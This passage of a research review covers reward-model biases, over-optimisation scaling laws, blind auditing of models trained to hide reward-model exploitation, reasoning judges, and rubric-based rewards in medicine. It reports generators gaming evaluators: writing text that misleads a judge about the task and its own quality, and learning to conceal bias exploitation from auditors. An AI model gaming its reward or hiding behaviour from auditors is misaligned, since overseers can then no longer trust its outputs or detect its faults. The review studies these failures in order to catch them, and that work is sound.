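In a reinforcement learning test with an exploitable code grader, a similar penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary drift penalty also stopped the hacking but lost most of that gain. A penalty like the first might have confined mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality, but it would not have stopped developers from copying Nerdy outputs into the training data for everything else.

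### Editing one attribute at a time

To tell whether a reward model scores answers higher because they mention goblins or because of their other features, an auditor needs pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mention goblins. *RATE* (2024) has a language model rewrite answers to estimate an attribute's average treatment effect, which is the expected change in reward when only that attribute changes.

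Rewriting tends to change other things too. The rewriter may tidy the grammar while removing the goblin, and the tidying may affect the reward model's score. RATE therefore rewrites twice, first removing the attribute and then restoring it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels much of the rewriter's influence, because the rewriter produced both.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds human judgements to such pairs to measure how often a reward model prefers the version with the suspect feature and how often it disagrees with people. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of humans, so the models were rewarding features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. This test is much better than OpenAI's comparison, but somebody still has to choose the features, and nobody would have chosen goblins in October 2025.

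### Searching without a suspect

Researchers keep finding preferences in reward models that no one had thought to list. Besides the familiar problems with length and overconfidence, *One Bias After Another* found that strong reward models favoured the styles of particular language models and were influenced by the order of answers.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for such biases and tried it on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a standard benchmark. They gave a language model sampled answers with their rewards and asked what the high-scoring ones had in common. Other models minimally edited answers to add or remove each proposed attribute. The search kept attributes that raised the reward but that a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated unfavourably, then generated variations on them.

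Across 20 topics, this produced 17 candidates in seven topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest began with a typo in one sampled answer. The search moved from spelling mistakes to repeated words, then to extra spacing, and finally to triple spaces between words. Triple spaces raised the reward by an average of 0.41 during the search, but the judge preferred the version with them only 3% of the time. Another candidate led the researchers to test invented details about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.52, and the judge preferred them in 15.6% of cases.

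This search might well have missed the goblins. When the researchers planted biases to test it, it worked best if a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share did not, so it is less suited to finding a rare word. It also discards any attribute the judge rates favourably, and a judge may rate a single mention of a goblin that way. The edits are imperfect too, and some biases may never matter because a generator would not find them, which could be true of triple spacing.

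Other searches make different compromises. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used just 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from the suspected biases made them more resistant to such cues, with little loss of general ability. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of preference data and found, for example, that a didactic opening predicted the preferred answer to mathematics problems. It examined the data without a reward model, so it identified shortcuts that a model could learn but could not show whether any model had learned them.

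*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) needs no hypothesis because it scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer. The results differed systematically depending on which language model the reward model was built from. The search is exhaustive only for one-token answers, and a word that scores well alone may do badly in a paragraph.

### Looking inside the data and the models

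Unnamed preferences can also be found with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, which people can often recognise as concepts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained them on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets of human comparisons. Each autoencoder had 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model named the features, and a regression estimated how each one related to people's choices after allowing for the length of the answers.

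The features recovered 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34 points. Relabelling the harmful examples behind the Arena result raised a safety score by 37% without hurting general performance. However, the feature effects are correlations, and a list of 32 features can cover few rare words. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the idea to the evaluator itself by building a reward model whose scores can be traced to a small number of features.

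For a problem like the goblins, it may be easier to inspect the generator. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary text and list the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. A model trained on cake recipes, for example, may make "cake" more likely even in unrelated passages. In models with planted biases, one pass pointed to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. Comparing GPT-5.1 with its predecessor might have put "goblin" near the top of the list, though it would not have identified the reward responsible.

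### Blind audits

All these methods need testing on cases where the answer is known. Anthropic created one such case by training a model to exploit 52 reward-model biases and to hide this. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Kocher and colleagues note that not all the teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeats the exercise with AI investigators. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic had used the same exercise to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

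Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained it on documents describing the biases and then on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers, leaving out five biases. The model learned to exploit those five as well. It would admit what it was doing until it was trained to conceal it, after which confessions fell almost to zero. One sparse autoencoder feature was still active when the model cited needless population figures, recommended films or exploited several other biases. The researchers don't know whether this feature would have been enough for an auditor who didn't already know what the model was doing.

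A larger test gives less reason for confidence in interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compared 13 sets of tools for finding them. An AI investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone. Adding a second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders helped little. Investigators sometimes neglected a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output.

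Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on example conversations. The habit of mentioning goblins also spread through examples, though it was plainly visible in GPT-5.1's responses. The investigators in these tests also knew there was something to find, whereas at OpenAI a researcher first had to question a few mentions of goblins.

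## Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge: accuracy tests against training results

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied over-optimisation by treating the judgements of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. This gave them a known answer to check against, as planting a hidden behaviour in a model does for researchers testing an audit. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its choices. The researchers then optimised generators against these imitators and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving. With human raters, each check would have needed a new round of ratings.

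### Gold reward rises, then falls

The imitators' scores kept climbing as optimisation continued, but gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves, one for best-of-N selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{BoN}}-\beta_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,d)\qquad\quad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

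Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting generator, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting generators. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes them. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on the drift penalty.) Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the imitator's size and training data.

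With best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The divergence for best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is easy to convert into a number of samples. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25, when N is about 1,400.

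Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. As the imitators grew, $\beta$ shrank smoothly, so larger imitators could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, although imitators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger generator gained less from optimisation because its outputs were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

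They attribute the eventual decline mostly to text unlike anything in the imitator's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the imitator may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

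*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of training data to the picture. In its theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the imitator and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. When $K$ is the smaller term, extra comparisons are wasted, and when $\log M$ is smaller, extra optimisation is wasted or harmful. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fit the prediction well. They used best-of-N and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, though, and did not train any generators.

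Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold if generators could actively manipulate their evaluators. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, updated the 2022 experiment in March 2026 with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores.

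Some of these judges learned to output a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, in two stages. They began by imitating both the gold judge's written reasoning and its scores, a process known as distillation. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of

$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ when the gold score was $s$, and −1 for an invalid answer. A prediction three points out therefore still earned 0.89. The second stage mainly cured a formatting problem, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

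Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.82. The reasoning judges scored 85.94 with 4 billion parameters and 89.34 with 8 billion. A developer with only these figures might well have picked the non-reasoning 14B judge over the reasoning 4B one, since its agreement was slightly higher and it output only a single digit.

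The researchers then used the judges to train three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Under the non-reasoning judges, most generators eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Scores from the gold judge rose for a while and then collapsed, much as in 2022. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Adding a drift penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights tried with that judge.

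Training against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges appeared to produce excellent generators. As before, the generators got nearly full marks from the judges that trained them, but this time their gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama generator. They found that it had learned to write text that misled the judge about what the user wanted and how good the response was, and that it consistently did this instead of the task.

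The gold judge's instructions already included a rule to mark down any output written to get a high score. The researchers added rules against this particular pattern, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. Outputs of this kind also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama generator won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The training did not involve GPT-4.1, and the benchmark used different prompts and paired comparisons instead of scores. The generators trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

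### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high gold scores.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning 14B | 87.82 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Non-reasoning 14B with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning 4B, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking, as with non-reasoning judges |
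| Reasoning 8B, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking, as with non-reasoning judges |
| Reasoning 4B, distilled | 85.94 | Very high |
| Reasoning 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Severe reward hacking |
| Reasoning 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| Reasoning 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Very high |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but only the distilled one led to high gold scores. Reasoning was therefore not enough unless the judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

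The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt. With these rubrics, the non-reasoning judge had the highest agreement with the gold judge of any judge in the table, but the generators trained with it still hacked it. Agreement with the gold judge was therefore not a reliable guide to training results.

For the effort test, the researchers distilled reasoning of different lengths, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Longer reasoning improved both results and agreement, so this test can't separate the two. Generators trained against the low-effort judge earned high rewards sooner than those trained against the medium-effort one, which is a reason to be wary of a fast-rising reward curve.

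Judges that compare two answers produced the same contrast. The non-reasoning version matched the gold judge's choices 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning version 94.8%. Each output's reward was the share of the other seven outputs in its group that it beat. Each group therefore needed at least 28 comparisons, instead of the 8 judgements needed for scoring, and training took about six times as long. The Llama generator trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to o3 on both, but it too relied on deceptive text.

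Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective if the aim is a high score from the gold judge, and that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. That conclusion holds for gold scores, but a high gold score was only a proxy for good answers, and training against the distilled judges did not produce good answers either. This failure is arguably worse, because people found it only by reading the outputs, while the collapse under the non-reasoning judges was visible on a chart.

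The most likely explanation is that distillation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skill. A judge trained only on scores develops its own way of predicting them, with its own flaws. When a generator exploits one of those flaws, the gold score usually drops because the gold judge doesn't share it. A judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning is more likely to have the same flaws, so outputs that exploit them tend to score well with both. This would explain why distillation was needed. It doesn't fully explain the GPT-4.1 result, since nobody had copied that model's reasoning, so part of the weakness is probably common to many language-model judges.

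A gold judge that supplies the training scores is also a poor independent check on the result. This is one reason the rubric experiments in the next section use panels of judges kept out of training. But the Arena-Hard result suggests that even a judge kept out of training may not be independent enough.

### What benchmarks predict

Developers usually choose reward models using public benchmarks. Like Liu and colleagues' agreement test, these measure how well an evaluator judges a fixed set of answers. RewardBench (2024), the first widely used benchmark, counts how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse training results.

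*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In most domains the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring, say, red to green.

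Malik and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted anything useful, and found that they did for best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on seven other tests.

The scores were at best a rough predictor of training results. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator with 17 reward models using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about the same improvement. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built from a different model family than the generator. Reward models trained on a different mix of prompts also did badly. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their generator's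 family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

The difference between the two uses makes sense because the generator doesn't change in best-of-N, so the reward model only has to rank 16 ordinary answers. During training, the generator keeps shifting towards answers that score well, including some that no benchmark contains. Malik and colleagues' training results may also overstate how well the reward models work, since they reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from each set of runs, and a generator that improved and then collapsed would still have counted as a success.

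More recent work mostly agrees. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that better RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better Arena-Hard results after training. How easily a generator could hack the reward model mattered more. The 7B reward model tended to make answers longer, while the 72B one kept their length much more stable and gave the best results. Arena-Hard also relies on a judge that generators can deceive, so it is an imperfect test of reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

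### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of the problem. It compares two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each judge then trained its own copy of the Qwen3-8B generator. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the generator trained by Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, mathematics and science, coding, and instruction-following. The one trained by RRM-32B collapsed.

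Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons the judges gave. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a kind answer with a clinical one. It correctly prefers the kind answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has bullet points. An accuracy benchmark counts this as a success, but a generator trained by this judge would learn to write bullet points.

They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons miss the relevant issue. The table shows how differently the two judges performed.

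| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Training a judge only on its verdicts can increase spurious correctness, where the verdict is right but the reasons are wrong. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they instead rewarded the judge only if a second model confirmed that its reasons matched a reference explanation, spurious correctness fell to 29.2% and accuracy reached 76.3%. Generators trained with such judges improved consistently.

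Two judges are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse. The measurements also depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. As expected given that role, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness. Still, gpt-oss-120b gave inadequate reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. This matters for the Meta and Yale experiment because a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn much of this weakness.

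### A perfect ranking can still be hacked

There are several theoretical reasons why accuracy is an incomplete measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely hard to meet, because if a generator can produce any mix of outputs and neither reward is constant, the proxy and the true reward must rank all possible generators in the same order.

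A proxy reward that ranks every answer correctly can still favor a worse generator. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0.2 and 0. The proxy ranks them correctly, so it would get a perfect accuracy score. A generator that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 0.2. One that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the first generator to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

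This shows that hacking is possible, but not that training will lead to it. In the example, a generator trained to the highest proxy reward would give the best answer every time. Skalse and colleagues also prove that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of generators.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding standard, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base generator's. This threshold is sensible for deciding whether training did net harm, but it would miss a generator that had passed the peak on Gao and colleagues' curves and lost most of a large improvement.

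### Accurate but slow to teach

An accurate reward model can also fail because the generator learns from it too slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers a particular generator is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a good answer gets 0.51 and a bad one 0.49, the order is right, but the small difference provides only a weak training signal.

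They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If two answers are equally likely, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for scores of 1 and 0. The variance is 2,500 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer. Since variance depends on the generator, the same reward model can train one generator well and another poorly. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' top-scoring reward models gave disappointing results when paired with the wrong family.

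Razin and colleagues tested this on a small language model, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. They created a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by pushing the true scores closer together without changing their order. This proxy improved the generator more slowly than several trained reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the generator's own answers correctly. Early in training, one of those models even did better than the true reward. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial proxy. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

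These results mostly cover short training runs. With longer training, the flawed reward models stopped helping sooner, and true reward could start to fall. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels some of the effect of low variance. Low variance is therefore a weaker objection to an accurate judge in GRPO than in the method Razin and colleagues mainly used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

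Some of a judge's errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator can get stuck on mediocre answers if it starts out producing them much more often than excellent ones. Scoring the mediocre answers too low steers training away from them. Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the generator almost never gives. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm in training. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

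### Rare but enormous errors

The size of an evaluator's worst errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are merely uncommon. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

Suppose one output in a million is worthless but receives a reward of 10,000 because of an error. If training makes such outputs a thousand times more common, they are still only one in a thousand, but the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is about 0.006, roughly a thirtieth of the divergence from picking the better of two outputs, so a drift penalty would barely increase. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a generator can reach any average reward this way, with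 almost no drift and no real improvement.

If the evaluator's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can rise without limit as the drift penalty is relaxed, provided that quality has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it. For example, an evaluator that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, which also affects quality.

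They found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Rare, enormous errors were therefore not an obvious danger in these models, but they could be in future evaluators.

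Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this kind of catastrophe. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment gave bounded rewards, with a maximum score of 9. The generators learned to score close to 9 on nearly every prompt, so they didn't need a rare output with an enormous score.

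## Written rubrics in medicine and science: errors of the judge and gaps in the criteria

Researchers first used rubrics to test language models. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Clinicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. A language model checks a chatbot's reply in each conversation against the criteria that apply to it.

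Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists as a training signal. They wanted a middle ground between answer keys, which open questions lack, and reward models, which tend to pick up superficial features such as length. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually working from a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood), the rubric gives the most weight to applying the right formula and recommending a safe first dose, and slightly less to explaining why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first.

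The simplest alternative is a judge that gives the whole answer a score from 1 to 10. A model trained with this judge scored 23.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. It scored 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric written from that answer. With rubrics written without a reference answer, the model scored 32.0%, so the expert knowledge in the reference mattered a lot. Rubrics also helped judges pick the better of two answers, and small judges benefited most.

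Developers can also read a rubric reward criterion by criterion, which they can't do with a single score. But Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Most later work has the judge decide each criterion separately and then adds up the weights.

### The formula

One common version of the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

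where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Desired qualities have positive weights and faults have negative ones.

Suppose a rubric has weights of +5, +3 and −2, where avoiding the fault with the negative weight earns 2 points. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 points out of 10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion, the reward rises to the maximum of 1.0, so the generator gains nothing by actually meeting that criterion.

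An answer that does nothing except avoid the fault gets 0.2. HealthBench instead subtracts the points for faults and divides by the positive points only, so the first answer would get 5/8, or 0.625, and the one that only avoids the fault would get 0.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tested how well rubric-based rewards hold up in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, or GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge in the Meta and Yale experiment. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

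The researchers wanted to know how much of what the generator learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A new credit counts as false only if every judge on the panel rejects it. If the new credits are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and all the judges reject only the one worth 3, the rate is 30% (3 of 10 points).

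| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Medicine, exploitation rate | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, agreement with panel before training | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Science, exploitation rate | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge looks much better on the agreement test than in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of its verdicts were false credits, but by the end of training about two thirds of its new credits were false. Part of this difference comes from how the second rate is defined. A judge that is inconsistent on a criterion creates a new credit each time it wrongly marks the criterion as met, and the rate can also rise because there are fewer real improvements left to credit.

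In medicine, the reward curves show that the panel's score for the model trained by the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, while the training judge's score kept rising. Neither a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 nor a larger generator prevented this. For generators with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, although the panel's scores were higher.

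HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, showed a similar difference between the judges. Training with the weak judge raised the score from the original model's 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, even training with the weak judge improved the model, though HealthBench is also rubric-based.

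### Three ways to give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits across the four training runs. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and summarised why the training judge had been wrong. A smaller model then sorted the summaries into types.

One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of the blood, increases more than red cells during pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. The table illustrates each type by applying this criterion to an invented answer.

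| Type of false credit | Share | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells." (No mention of dilution) |
| Content inferred but not stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." (The judge fills in the reason) |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in many ways." |

The judges had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so the most common type of false credit was a failure to follow instructions. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Rubric writers should therefore expect a stronger judge to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. They could avoid many of the most common type by splitting compound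 criteria into separate ones.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

False credit doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

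The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Calling these judges "rubric-free" is a little misleading. They had instructions to consider a list of qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes exactly the faults that the trained model had developed. Judges with a neutral prompt might have preferred the original model less often.

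The result was also much weaker on HealthBench's own prompts. Overall quality there fell by 0.24 points, and the judges preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

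The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. It satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false showed no such correlation, so the model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

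This evidence is correlational because the researchers never changed the mix of criteria and retrained the model. Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out prompt difficulty as the explanation. But length, rubric satisfaction and false claims all rose during training, so they would be correlated even if something else drove all three. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### Changing how the criteria add up

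*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports some of the missing experiments and attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets points on some criteria make up for points lost on others. If telling a parent to go to hospital is worth 5 points and five routine tips are worth 1 point each, a generator can leave out the hospital advice and recover all 5 points by adding the tips.

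Before any training, the researchers measured this incentive by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards and scored the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria.

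| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion about staying on point | 33.7 | 34.2 |
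| Rewritten groups plus that criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

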